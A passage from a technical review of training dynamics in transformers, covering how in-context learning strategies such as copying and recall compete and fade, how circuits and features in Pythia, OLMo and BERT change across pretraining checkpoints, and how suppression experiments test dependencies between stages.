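In the staircase, learning z_1 strengthens the gradient toward z_2, and z_1 remains part of the answer. Likewise, in the attention models of Rende and colleagues, the weights that captured pairs multiplied the gradients for triples. In the task with two outputs, the 4-gram head leaves the induction head's gradients unchanged, so it neither helps nor delays that head. In the Markov chain task, the unigram solution can keep weights at the wrong values, and it gives the first layer little signal about which positions to attend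 to.

A simple solution can also take over the output. Suppose a prediction mixes two mechanisms a and b,

p = θ · p_a + (1 − θ) · p_b

where θ is learned too. The gradient that reaches each mechanism is proportional to its share of the mixture. If a is ahead early on, θ rises and b learns more slowly, even if b would have been better in the end. Gibson and colleagues tested this idea by training on a limited number of chains, so that the model could either memorise them or learn the general bigram rule. Near the boundary, at 94 chains, runs that differed only in their random seed split into two groups: some formed an induction head early, and others had not moved to the general rule after 50,000 steps. Slowing the growth of previous-token attention roughly doubled the number of chains needed for the general rule to win. Giving the model the identity of each chain, which makes memorising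 easier, raised it about tenfold.

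## In-context learning that appears and is then replaced

In Gibson and colleagues' Markov chain runs, memorising could keep a model from ever learning the general rule. A model can also learn a general rule early and lose it much later. Singh, Chan and colleagues found this in a 12-layer transformer that learned to label pictures of handwritten characters (*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2023).

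Each training sequence had eight labelled pictures, followed by one without a label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled one, and each of the 1,600 characters kept its label throughout training. The model could find a matching picture in the sequence and copy its label, which is in-context learning, or it could recall the label from its weights. To measure copying alone, Singh and colleagues relabelled the pictures at random with 0 and 1, which made recall useless. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined over as many as 50 million training steps, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier work on the same task had stopped training at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked.

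Making the model deeper had no consistent effect on the decline of in-context learning. The decline was slower with more characters, and it came later when some characters were moderately more common than others. Natural language has both properties, and Singh and colleagues suggest this may be why nobody had reported such a decline in large language models, though they did not test any.

One proposed explanation for the loss of copying is that it competes with recall for space in the residual stream. Models with a wider stream lost copying more slowly, although width gave no consistent benefit when the data permitted only copying. Penalizing large weights seemed to stop the decline, at least for the length of the training runs. Penalizing only the MLP layers or only the image encoder also made the decline milder, but penalizing only attention did not. These results are reasonable evidence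 of competition, but they don't show which components changed.

### A hybrid of copying and recall

For *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh and several of the same colleagues looked for those components in a much smaller transformer. It had two attention layers of eight heads each, with about 33,000 weights in total, a 64-dimensional residual stream and no MLPs. Each sequence had two labelled pictures of characters followed by an unlabelled one, whose class matched one of the two. Flipping and rotating the characters produced 12,800 classes of 20 pictures each.

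They used four tests to separate the possible strategies. Suppose that pictures of class X always had the label 23 in training, Y had 24 and Z had 25, and that the last picture in each test is an X:

| Test | Labelled pictures | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | X with 0, Y with 1 | 0 requires copying from the matching picture |
| Pure recall | Y with 24, Z with 25 | 23 has to come from the weights alone |
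| Constrained recall | Y with 23, Z with 25 | 23 requires recall, but the label is there to pick out |
| Flip | X with 24, Y with 23 | 24 indicates copying, 23 indicates recall |

Copying dominated at first. The two strategies then coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and the answers on the flip test gradually shifted from the copied label to the recalled one. At the end of training the model scored 98.7% on constrained recall. It learned almost no pure recall, scoring 0.08% even in a run 16 times as long. So the strategy that replaced copying still depends on the context, because the model can give the label it learned for an X only if that label appears somewhere in the sequence.

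In the finished model, the second-layer heads attend from the last picture to the label paired with its class in training, regardless of which picture that label now follows. They then copy the label to the output. The team confirmed the copying step by setting a head's attention by hand, and the output followed the attention almost perfectly.

### Exchanging layers between checkpoints

To locate the change, the team combined layers from different checkpoints of the same run, with no further training. They first gave every checkpoint the second layer and unembedding from the end of training. Apart from an initial flat period, each hybrid behaved like the checkpoint that supplied its first layer. Hybrids with a first layer from the copying period still copied, even though their second layer came from a model that had stopped copying.

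The opposite experiment combined the embedding and first layer from one checkpoint with the second layers of later checkpoints. The hybrids still behaved like the checkpoint that supplied the first layer, and the change of strategy did not occur. Together, the two experiments locate the change in the first half of the network.

While copying dominates, first-layer heads at each label attend to the picture just before it, as in an ordinary induction circuit. Later, they attend to the label itself.

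The same second layer can then give either answer on the flip test, where X comes with 24 and Y with 23. During the copying period, the first layer adds information about picture X to the position of label 24. The second layer finds the position that matches the last picture, X, and copies its label, 24. After the switch, the first layer writes something that depends only on the label. The team believes this resembles a typical picture of the label's class, so that the position of 23 now looks like an X. The second layer makes the same comparison but copies 23. The team could not check directly what the first layer writes, but the exchanges suggest that the second layer does the same job throughout.

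By the definitions used here, training retained the second layer's matching and copying function and repurposed the first-layer heads. Exchanging whole layers is a stronger test than the ablations that showed heads changing roles in the two-layer language model, but it could miss changes in individual second-layer heads that cancelled out.

The finished second layer also depends heavily on the first. When the team removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, accuracy on constrained recall fell from 98.7% to 57.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing its contribution to the values had a similar effect. Yet a one-layer model can learn constrained recall just as well, so the task doesn't require this dependence.

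### How the strategies cooperate and compete

Constrained recall develops after copying and uses the same second layer, but it did not need copying in order to form. The team tested this by preventing the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training. Copying never appeared, and constrained recall still developed almost as usual.

Copying, however, seems to benefit from the strategy that later replaces it. When the team reassigned the labels for every sequence, so that only copying could work, the model plateaued for a long time. It learned to copy much faster on the ordinary data, where the other strategy could also work. When the team repeated the copying-only training with the second layer and unembedding fixed at their final values from the ordinary run, the model learned to copy quickly.

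Those final weights may have helped because they had been through a copying period. For a stricter test, the team trained a model on data that only constrained recall could solve, then put its second layer from various checkpoints into new models. Second layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences let a new model learn copying. Earlier ones had not developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialised. A second layer can therefore become useful for copying even if the model it came from never copied.

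The team called this mixture "coopetition", a term from game theory. The strategies cooperate because both need the same second layer, and compete because a first-layer head cannot attend fully to both the previous picture and the label. In this account, copying appears because it lowers the loss, lies close to the path towards constrained recall and can be learned faster. It doesn't seem to depend on a lucky initialisation. When the team disabled the three first-layer heads most responsible for copying and retrained from the same starting weights, copying still appeared, slightly later.

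Their mathematical model reduces each strategy to three vectors that all have to be right. Copying uses a, b and c, and constrained recall uses d, b and c, so b and c stand for the shared second layer. If a₀, b₀, c₀ and d₀ are the correct values, the errors of the two strategies are

A = ‖a₀⊗b₀⊗c₀ − a⊗b⊗c‖²  and  D = ‖d₀⊗b₀⊗c₀ − d⊗b⊗c‖²

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. Gradient descent then minimises

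loss = (A + μ) · D + α‖a⊗d‖²

The two errors are multiplied together, so eliminating either one removes most of the loss. With perfect copying, A is zero, but the remaining loss of μD still weakly favours learning constrained recall. The last term penalises having both a and d, which represents competition for the first layer.

In the simulations, d has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20, which makes constrained recall slower to learn. Copying forms first and trains b and c. Then d slowly grows, and the last term pushes a back to zero. Constrained recall also gets slightly worse for a moment just as copying forms. The team then found a similar dip in the real transformer, which they do not fully understand.

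If μ is zero, copying has no disadvantage and persists. The team reasoned that copying is at a disadvantage in the real task because it has to match two different drawings of the same character, whereas recall maps each drawing to a fixed label. They therefore made the matching picture in the sequence identical to the last one. With this change, copying persisted in the two-layer model. In the 12-layer setup from 2023, it showed no sign of declining by the end of the run, but the ordinary run used for comparison had not completely lost copying by then either.

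### Linear regression from examples

In the labelling task, both strategies give the right answer on nearly every training sequence. Their differences are easier to calculate for in-context linear regression. Each sequence contains pairs of an input x and an output y = t·x + noise, and the model has to predict the next output. The hidden vector t, called the task, stays the same within a sequence.

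Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer of about 50,000 parameters on this problem, in addition to their language model. They drew a new task for every sequence, so the model had no fixed set of tasks to memorise. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to predict zero, the best guess without any context. From then until about step 40,000, it learned to use the examples. Between then and step 320,000, its predictions kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs.

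The weights mentioned earlier shrank during this later period. Many weights in the final normalisation layer ended up at zero, so the model's prediction depended on only a handful of dimensions of the residual stream. In-context learning persisted but became more fragile. Hoogland and colleagues did not show that the shrinking weights caused the fragility, or test whether restoring them would reverse it. If those weights had supported predictions for large inputs, training has erased them, since a weight of zero holds no trace of its former value.

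Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a case in which the model can memorise. They trained two-layer transformers of 2.65 million parameters on a fixed set of M tasks, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768. One way to predict is ridge regression, which estimates the task from the examples alone:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

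Here X and Y hold the inputs and outputs seen so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The alternative is a weighted average of the M training tasks, in which task t_m has a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ(y − t_m·x)² / 2σ²)

so that tasks that fit the examples badly count for almost nothing.

Suppose x is a single number, the training tasks are slopes of 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.125, the value in these experiments. After one example with x = 1 and y = 0.5, ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.44. The memorising method estimates almost exactly 1, because a slope of −1 fits much worse. If the sequence comes from the training set, the slope is likely to be 1 and the memorising method does better. If it comes from a new task with a slope of 0.5, ridge regression is nearly right. Further examples would bring its estimate closer to 0.5, while the memorising method would stay near 1.

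Transformers trained on few tasks went straight to the memorising solution. Those trained on 362 or more settled on ridge regression and stayed there. With between 16 and 128 tasks, their loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as they came to behave like the memorising method. Carroll and colleagues also tracked the models' predictions on a shared training task and found that the paths of these predictions bent further towards ridge regression as the number of tasks increased. Panwar and colleagues had noticed the rise in loss in 2024.

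All of this evidence concerns predictions, so it cannot show whether the memorising solution reused parts of the ridge solution, replaced them or left them unused. Exchanging layers, as in the labelling task, would be a good next experiment.

### Competing algorithms in Markov chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of reversal in two-layer transformers, and they did look inside the models. They trained the transformers on sets of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains, each with ten possible tokens.

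They compared the models with four algorithms. Two predict the next token using only counts from the current sequence, one counting single tokens and the other counting pairs. The other two use those counts to find the memorised chains that best fit the sequence, then predict from the chains' stored transition probabilities. With 64 chains, the model moved from counting single tokens to counting pairs. After about 1,000 steps, it began to shift slowly towards using pair counts to find memorised chains, which gives a lower loss on the training chains and a higher loss on new ones.

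Park and colleagues fitted each checkpoint's predictions as a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions. They fitted the weights only on training chains, but the same weights also predicted how the loss on new chains would fall and then rise. The training loss changed smoothly and showed little sign of the switch. The fit is very close, but it describes only the model's outputs.

Their evidence from inside the model is preliminary but more informative. They could reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from MLP neurons after the return to retrieval, but not while pair counting dominated. The memorised chains therefore seem to be new structure that was not already complete in the weights during pair counting. It is less clear what happened to the attention heads that had counted pairs. Retrieval by pairs also depends on which token followed which, so it may well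 have kept using those heads, much as constrained recall kept using the second layer.

Making the residual stream four times as wide meant that pair counting appeared only with 16 times as many chains, apparently because the larger model memorised them sooner. In the labelling task, by contrast, Singh and colleagues had found in 2023 that a wider stream helped copying last. More capacity can both reduce competition for space and speed up memorising, and it's hard to predict which effect will be larger.

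### Why the general solution comes first

In these tasks the specialised solution replaces the general one because it eventually has a lower loss on the training data. It is harder to explain why the general solution appears first. Carroll and colleagues argue that it does so because it is simpler. The free-energy formula from the two-layer language model favours a simple solution early in training and a more accurate but complex one later. They estimated complexity with the local learning coefficient and found that the specialised solution's complexity rose with the number of memorised tasks, passing that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the temporary ridge stage begins to appear.

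This explains why the model goes straight to memorising when there are few tasks and takes longer to switch when there are more. It also predicts that every model will eventually switch, but those trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training and loss of plasticity as possible reasons, and add that gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian formula here. The measured complexity of the memorising solution also stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, so the transformers may have memorised only an approximation.

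Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used a similar trade-off to make numerical predictions. They treated a transformer's output as a mixture of a memorising and a generalising predictor, and calculated each predictor's share from its loss and complexity. With three fitted parameters and no access to the model's weights, they closely predicted its outputs in a simple counting task, linear regression and classification, including under conditions not used for fitting. As their theory implies, the time before memorising took over grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

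The 2023 result with a weight penalty also fits this account, since copying survived when large weights were penalized. But simplicity does not explain the result on copying-only data. Copying should be no more complex there than on the ordinary data, and learning it improves the model more because nothing else works. A trade-off between loss and complexity would therefore suggest that copying appears at least as quickly, but it appeared much more slowly. The shared second layer better explains this delay. The two accounts are compatible, since the trade-off concerns which solution a model favours at each point in training, while the shared layer concerns which parts are available to build it from.

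### Whether the lost strategy can be recovered

The layer exchange shows that the second layer from the end of training can still support copying, but only when paired with a first layer from earlier in training. No one has reported recovering the previous-token heads from the final first layer alone, so their old function may be erased or merely unused.

During retraining, a new first layer learned copying quickly when paired with the final second layer from the ordinary run, so about half of the lost circuit survives in a usable form. Second layers taken from late in the training of the model that saw only constrained recall did not help in this way. The ordinary run's second layer may have stayed suitable for copying because the model had once copied, or because its data rewarded copying until the end of training. The two runs differ in both respects, so comparing them can't separate these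 explanations.

In another experiment, *Strategy Coopetition* took checkpoints from the model trained only on constrained recall and continued training them on the ordinary data. Copying appeared for a while in training from an early checkpoint, but not at all from a late one. This doesn't establish that the loss of copying is permanent, because these models had never learned to copy, and the late ones could already solve the ordinary task. A more direct test would be to continue training the finished ordinary model on data that requires copying, and compare how quickly it learns to copy with how quickly a new model does.

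Copying has also returned without any intervention, after fading in a two-layer model with MLPs trained on 12,800 classes with only five pictures each. The team mentions this mainly as a reason for leaving MLPs out of their main analysis, because the return made the final strategy hard to identify. They did not trace whether the model reused its old previous-token heads or formed new ones.

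## Circuits and features across the pretraining of larger models

The labelling transformer in which recall replaced copying was tiny and learned a single task. Language models learn many tasks at once from text that wasn't designed to teach them, and their circuits can run through a dozen or more layers. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia language models over 300 billion tokens of training. They measured behaviour in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion.

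### Four tasks and a circuit search

In the first task, indirect object identification, the model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should rate "Mary" as a more likely next word than "John". The other three tasks are choosing a pronoun that fits a name, giving a war an end year later than its start year, and making a verb agree with its subject. All four are easy enough that every model except the smallest eventually performed about equally well. Once a model had learned a task, its performance rarely fell by much.

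To find the circuit for a task, Tigges and colleagues treated the model as a network of attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds another. They also wrote a corrupted version of each input, such as one in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". They used the model's gradients to estimate how much performance would change if a single edge carried its value from the corrupted input. They then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when every other edge carried corrupted values. This search involves no training, so it is less likely than the search for bigram subnetworks to create the function it finds.

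### The heads change and the algorithm stays

In Pythia 160M, several heads lost their roles long after the model had learned the tasks, but the model's performance stayed stable. Head 4:6 began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5:9, the main head for predicting the next item in a sequence such as "11, 12", lost that behaviour near the end of training, just as head 11:0 gained it.

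Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the algorithm for indirect object identification had changed along with the heads. In the fully trained model, induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads, named after the subject whose name they suppress, pass this information to name-mover heads, which use it to attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the repeated name. For the first step, the larger models also use heads that detect repeated tokens.

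For each step, the team measured how much of the possible damage came from disrupting the heads that should carry it out. Suppose that disrupting everything the name-mover heads receive lowers the logit difference between the two names by 2, and disrupting only what they receive from the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.5. The S-inhibition heads then score 75%. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. No score shifted sharply when individual heads changed roles.

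So whether training retains earlier structure depends on whether we mean particular heads or the steps they perform. Training reassigned or disabled head 4:6 but kept the name-moving step. The task also builds on induction, which forms at around 2 billion tokens, because the S-inhibition heads depend on what induction heads write. They need some head to perform induction, but not necessarily the one that performed it first.

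Tigges and colleagues did not establish how one head takes over from another. The new head might write the same signal to the same part of the residual stream, so that later heads could keep reading it without changing. Or it might write a different signal, and the later heads might adapt to it. Putting the new head into an earlier checkpoint would help distinguish these possibilities.

Their test is also limited because they chose the heads afresh at each checkpoint and scored them against the finished model's algorithm. A second mechanism that operated early and later disappeared would therefore appear only as part of the unexplained share. They also tested algorithmic stability on only one task. In the circuit searches, larger models tended to keep more of the same components from one checkpoint to the next, although the pronoun circuit could change considerably even late in training.

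### Dating a stage through a changing output matrix

Later work has cast some doubt on the early dates. Tigges and colleagues scored some heads through the unembedding matrix, which is itself still changing early in training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separated the two kinds of change. If h is the final state of the residual stream and w is a token's row in the unembedding matrix, the token's logit is h·w, and between two checkpoints it changes by

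Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

The middle term can change a prediction even if the state h stays the same. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", the state of Pythia 1B at step 1,000 favours "is" when decoded with that checkpoint's unembedding matrix, but "are" when decoded with the final checkpoint's.

In three Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the unembedding matrix changed most between about steps 500 and 1,600, or roughly 1 to 3.4 billion tokens. This overlaps with when Tigges et al. saw the first components form, so a head may have written useful information before its score could reflect it. He et al. also trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast this matrix learned. Models with a faster matrix expressed information sooner after it became available, and their final loss hardly changed. This possible delay affects later role changes much less, since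 head 4:6 stopped copying names at 30 billion tokens, long after the matrix's fastest change.

### Induction first, attention sinks later

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) screened every attention head in three language models at up to ten checkpoints each. The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. Xu gave them random tokens in which a pair A B was followed later by another A. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended from the second A to B at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other position.

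Many heads in trained language models become attention sinks, which direct much of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. Xu found that induction formed well before sinks became common:

| Model | At least three induction heads | At least half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | about 6 billion tokens | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 419 billion |

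The checkpoints are far apart, so these dates are only upper limits. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens. In Pythia, sinks already made up 10.9% of heads at 6 billion tokens, and Xu could not tell which came first without a checkpoint between 1 and 6 billion. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7.4% to 70.3% between two consecutive checkpoints, while in the other two models it rose gradually. Sinks first appeared around the middle of each network and never appeared in its first two layers.

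Heads can also show signs of change before they become induction heads. Xu collected a head's outputs over many sequences and calculated

PR = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

where p_i is the share of the outputs' squared size that lies along the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If the outputs lie along one direction, PR is 1, and if they spread equally over ten, it is 10. For Pythia's strongest induction head, PR rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, but the head met the induction threshold only at 6.3 billion. It may have been preparing for induction or doing something else, like the future induction heads that predicted memorised phrases in the two-layer language model. PR alone cannot distinguish these.

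### Where the early induction heads go

The heads that first perform induction often differ from those that perform it at the end. In Pythia, five heads passed the screen at 6 billion tokens, and two of them were among the final three. The two sets therefore shared two of six distinct heads, an overlap of 33%. The overlap was also 33% in OLMo, and it was 29% in OLMoE. In OLMo, all the early heads remained, and the overlap was low only because others joined.

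Xu removed heads that had lost their induction pattern and measured the change in the finished model's accuracy on the random sequences. One head that had never performed induction served as a comparison:

| Heads removed | What they had become | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three in Pythia | attention sinks | +0.3 points |
| 10:2 in OLMoE | attention sink | −0.3 points |
| 6:1 in OLMoE | attends to repeats of the current token | −3.1 points |
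| 3:15 in OLMoE | always attended to repeats | −3.2 points |

Removing the three Pythia heads at 6 billion tokens had reduced accuracy by 10.2 points, so they did lose their part in induction. Xu did not test whether the heads' weights could still perform it, so the old function may be either unused or erased. Head 6:1, by contrast, no longer had an induction pattern but still mattered. The finished models were right only about 4 to 5% of the time, so a loss of 3.1 points is most of their accuracy.

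Xu explains this by treating detecting repeats as a step in induction, which would make head 6:1 a repurposed part of the same circuit. That is plausible, but the basic circuit of a previous-token head and an induction head has no such step. The ablation shows that the head contributes to induction, but not how. Each model was trained only once, and only OLMoE had heads that changed in this way.

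Heads that become attention sinks appear to stay sinks. Under a stricter threshold, the number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no head stopped being a sink after becoming one. Some early induction heads became sinks, but the models still performed induction, as the 160-million-parameter model did after losing some of its first induction heads.

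### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Some induction heads seem to take on a more abstract role. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) studies function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt demonstrates. Suppose a prompt pairs words with their opposites, such as "hot" with "cold", and ends with a new word, "fast". Shuffling the answers hides the task. If replacing one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts makes the model more likely to answer "slow", that head carries information about the task. A head's function-vector score is the average increase in the probability of the correct answer across many tasks.

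Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But function-vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two behaviours are related.

Yin and Steinhardt then followed the heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. In every model, "many" of the final function-vector heads had first scored highly on induction, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. They give no count, and elsewhere they say only "some". They never saw a function-vector head become an induction head.

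Their ablations suggest that the later role matters more for learning from examples. They gave fully trained models ten worked examples of a task and measured accuracy on a new example. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. When they spared the strongest function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did little more harm than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably when they spared the strongest induction heads.

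This complicates Crosbie and Shutova's conclusion, from earlier ablations, that induction heads were essential for pattern matching, because some of the heads they removed may also have carried function vectors. Induction heads remained important by the older measure of in-context learning, the difference between the loss early and late in a long text. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed with size.

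Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism. This fits the function-vector heads that had high induction scores earlier in training, but others had low scores throughout, so a head can become a function-vector head without first doing induction itself. Such a head might still have needed induction elsewhere in the model. Yin and Steinhardt also consider whether the heads that seem to change are performing several functions at once, which would spread out their attention and lower their induction scores. In that case, the heads have partly kept their original role.

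Accuracy on the worked-example tasks began to rise around step 1,000, long before the function-vector heads appeared, so something else must have supported this early learning. Induction is the obvious candidate. The ablations covered only finished models, so they do not show whether induction heads were essential at that stage and became less important later.

### Matching features across checkpoints

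Heads are easy to follow because their positions in the network are fixed, but a model can also represent information in combinations of many neurons. A sparse dictionary describes each activation vector as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Some features respond to recognisable things, such as plural nouns. Researchers usually learn features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs activations while keeping most features inactive.

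Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint makes it hard to follow a feature from one checkpoint to the next. He and colleagues note that dictionaries learn partly different features even when only the random seed differs, so a feature that seems to disappear may only have been missed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also lists this instability among the challenges of sparse autoencoders.

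Crosscoders avoid the matching problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints together. If x_c is the activation vector at checkpoint c, a crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)  and  x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and x̂_c is the reconstructed vector. For each token, a feature has a single strength in f, shared by all the checkpoints, but its direction in D_c can differ between them. If that direction has almost no length at an early checkpoint and a substantial length later, the feature has emerged. If it shrinks, the feature has faded, and if it turns, the feature has rotated.

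A rotated feature may carry the same information in a form that old components can no longer use. Suppose its direction is (1, 0) at one checkpoint and (0, 1) at a later one. A head that reads only the first coordinate would receive the feature at the first checkpoint and nothing at the second. The components that read the feature would have to change too for the rest of the model to keep using it.

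In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to follow features through pretraining. Most features began to form around the same point, while more complex patterns emerged later. They interpret this as a statistical learning phase followed by a feature learning phase, which fits the early n-gram stages in Pythia.

### Features that persist, fade or combine

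Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tracked what features contribute to a particular task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They studied the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters each, using crosscoders with 16,384 features. For each checkpoint, they estimated how much switching off a feature would change the model's preference for the correct verb. They then expressed the size of each effect as a share of the total across three checkpoints:

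share at c = |effect at c| / Σ |effects at all three checkpoints|

Some features of Pythia 1B show how much these shares can vary:

| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
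| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues observed a general shift from features for particular word pieces to features for grammatical categories. Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% by 4 billion training tokens and then stayed level, but the features behind it kept changing. Many of the most important features mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, while others mattered almost exclusively at one of those points. Bayazit and colleagues did not report what share of all features persisted or disappeared.

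In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some features persisted with almost equal effects. One that responded to relative pronouns in several languages had effect shares of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32 at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. Other early features worked in only one language, such as one that detected main verbs in English. By the end of training, the most important features for number agreement overlapped more across languages, especially those written in the Latin script. Bayazit and colleagues describe this as single-language features merging into shared ones, but overlap would also increase if a new shared feature replaced several old ones.

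When a feature's share is zero, the model may still represent it in the middle layer without using it for verb agreement, or may use it for another task. Features can also move to another layer, where this crosscoder would not find them. Comparing a feature's effect with the length of its direction would help separate unused features from absent ones, at least in the layer under study. Bayazit and colleagues classified features mainly by their effects, which they estimated from gradients.

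A feature matched across checkpoints may also be used differently at each one. Because its dictionary is shared, a crosscoder assigns each feature one strength across checkpoints, but this does not constrain what later layers do with the feature. The formula for the shares discards the sign of each effect. A feature that raised the logit of the correct verb early in training and lowered it by the same amount later would therefore have equal shares at the two checkpoints, and would look retained even though its role had reversed.

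## Experiments that change the early stage and observe the later one

Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism, and examining more checkpoints would not settle whether it does. If structure A appears before ability B in every run, B may need A, both may need something the model learned earlier, or B may take longer to learn. Ablating A in the finished model does not distinguish between these explanations either, because B could have formed without A and come to rely on it later.

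An intervention changes the early stage (A) during training and as little else as possible. If the later stage (B) needs A, delaying A should delay B. If both instead depend on something else, B should appear at its usual time.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

BERT is a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained its 12-layer version, with about 110 million parameters, and studied syntactic attention structure, the tendency of particular attention heads to attend to particular grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", one head may link "nests" to its adjective "ugly", and another may link it to the verb "builds".

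To measure the structure, the researchers picked the attention head that best identified each type of grammatical relation and counted how often its strongest attention linked a word to its grammatical parent. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable, so guessing scores 50%. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence with "himself".

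The attention structure appeared abruptly, well after step 10,000, and the loss fell steeply. The structure then levelled off, but the loss kept falling and BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply. All three runs went through the two transitions in this order. But across 25 other BERT models that differed only in their random seed, the strength of the structure did not correlate with loss or BLiMP accuracy.

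Chen and colleagues then added a term to the training loss,

loss = masked-word loss + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

where the sum runs over grammatically related pairs of words. For each pair, γ is the highest attention weight that any head gives from x_i to x_j, plus the highest in the other direction. If these are 0.6 and 0.3, γ is 0.9, and with λ = 0.001 the pair adds 0.0009 to the loss. A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. Because γ takes the maximum over all heads, a model cannot escape the penalty by moving the pattern to another head.

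After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

| Syntactic attention structure | Loss | GLUE (language understanding) | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues suppressed the early structure throughout training, which removed both transitions and lowered BLiMP accuracy by seven points. When they changed the timing of the first transition, the second still came after it. This is much stronger evidence that the second depends on the first than their order alone would be. But the suppressed models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing, so the structure is necessary for only part of what BLiMP measures.

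Promoting the structure left grammatical accuracy on BLiMP unchanged. A model may need a certain amount of the structure to learn grammar but not benefit from more, which would also explain why the amount of structure and BLiMP accuracy were not correlated across seeds.

The penalty also discourages attention to nearby words, because grammatically related words are often close together, and attention in the suppressed models did depend less on distance. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause may be something closely associated with the structure rather than the structure itself. The penalty also stayed on while grammar would have been developing, so the result doesn't establish whether grammar needs the structure to form or only to operate.

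### Brief suppression and a rival strategy

The suppressed models' loss fell sharply at around step 6,000, before the ordinary models' loss dropped. Chen and colleagues attribute this early fall to an alternative strategy that relies on distant context. When they limited how much text the models could see around a hidden word, the suppressed models improved first with the longest stretches and later with shorter ones.

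The effect of lifting the penalty depended on timing. When it was lifted after 3,000 steps, the attention structure formed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. Lifting it at around step 6,000, midway through the alternative strategy's rise, produced the worst models. When the penalty lasted longer, the attention structure no longer rose abruptly, but the models were less damaged than those from step 6,000. The two strategies therefore seem to compete, and whichever forms first can keep the other from developing fully.

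Brief suppression lowered the loss by only 0.02, and this advantage was no longer significant in longer runs. The penalty also ended thousands of steps before the structure normally appears, so the experiment changed the period leading up to the early stage and did not test skipping the stage itself.

### Suppressing induction in a language model

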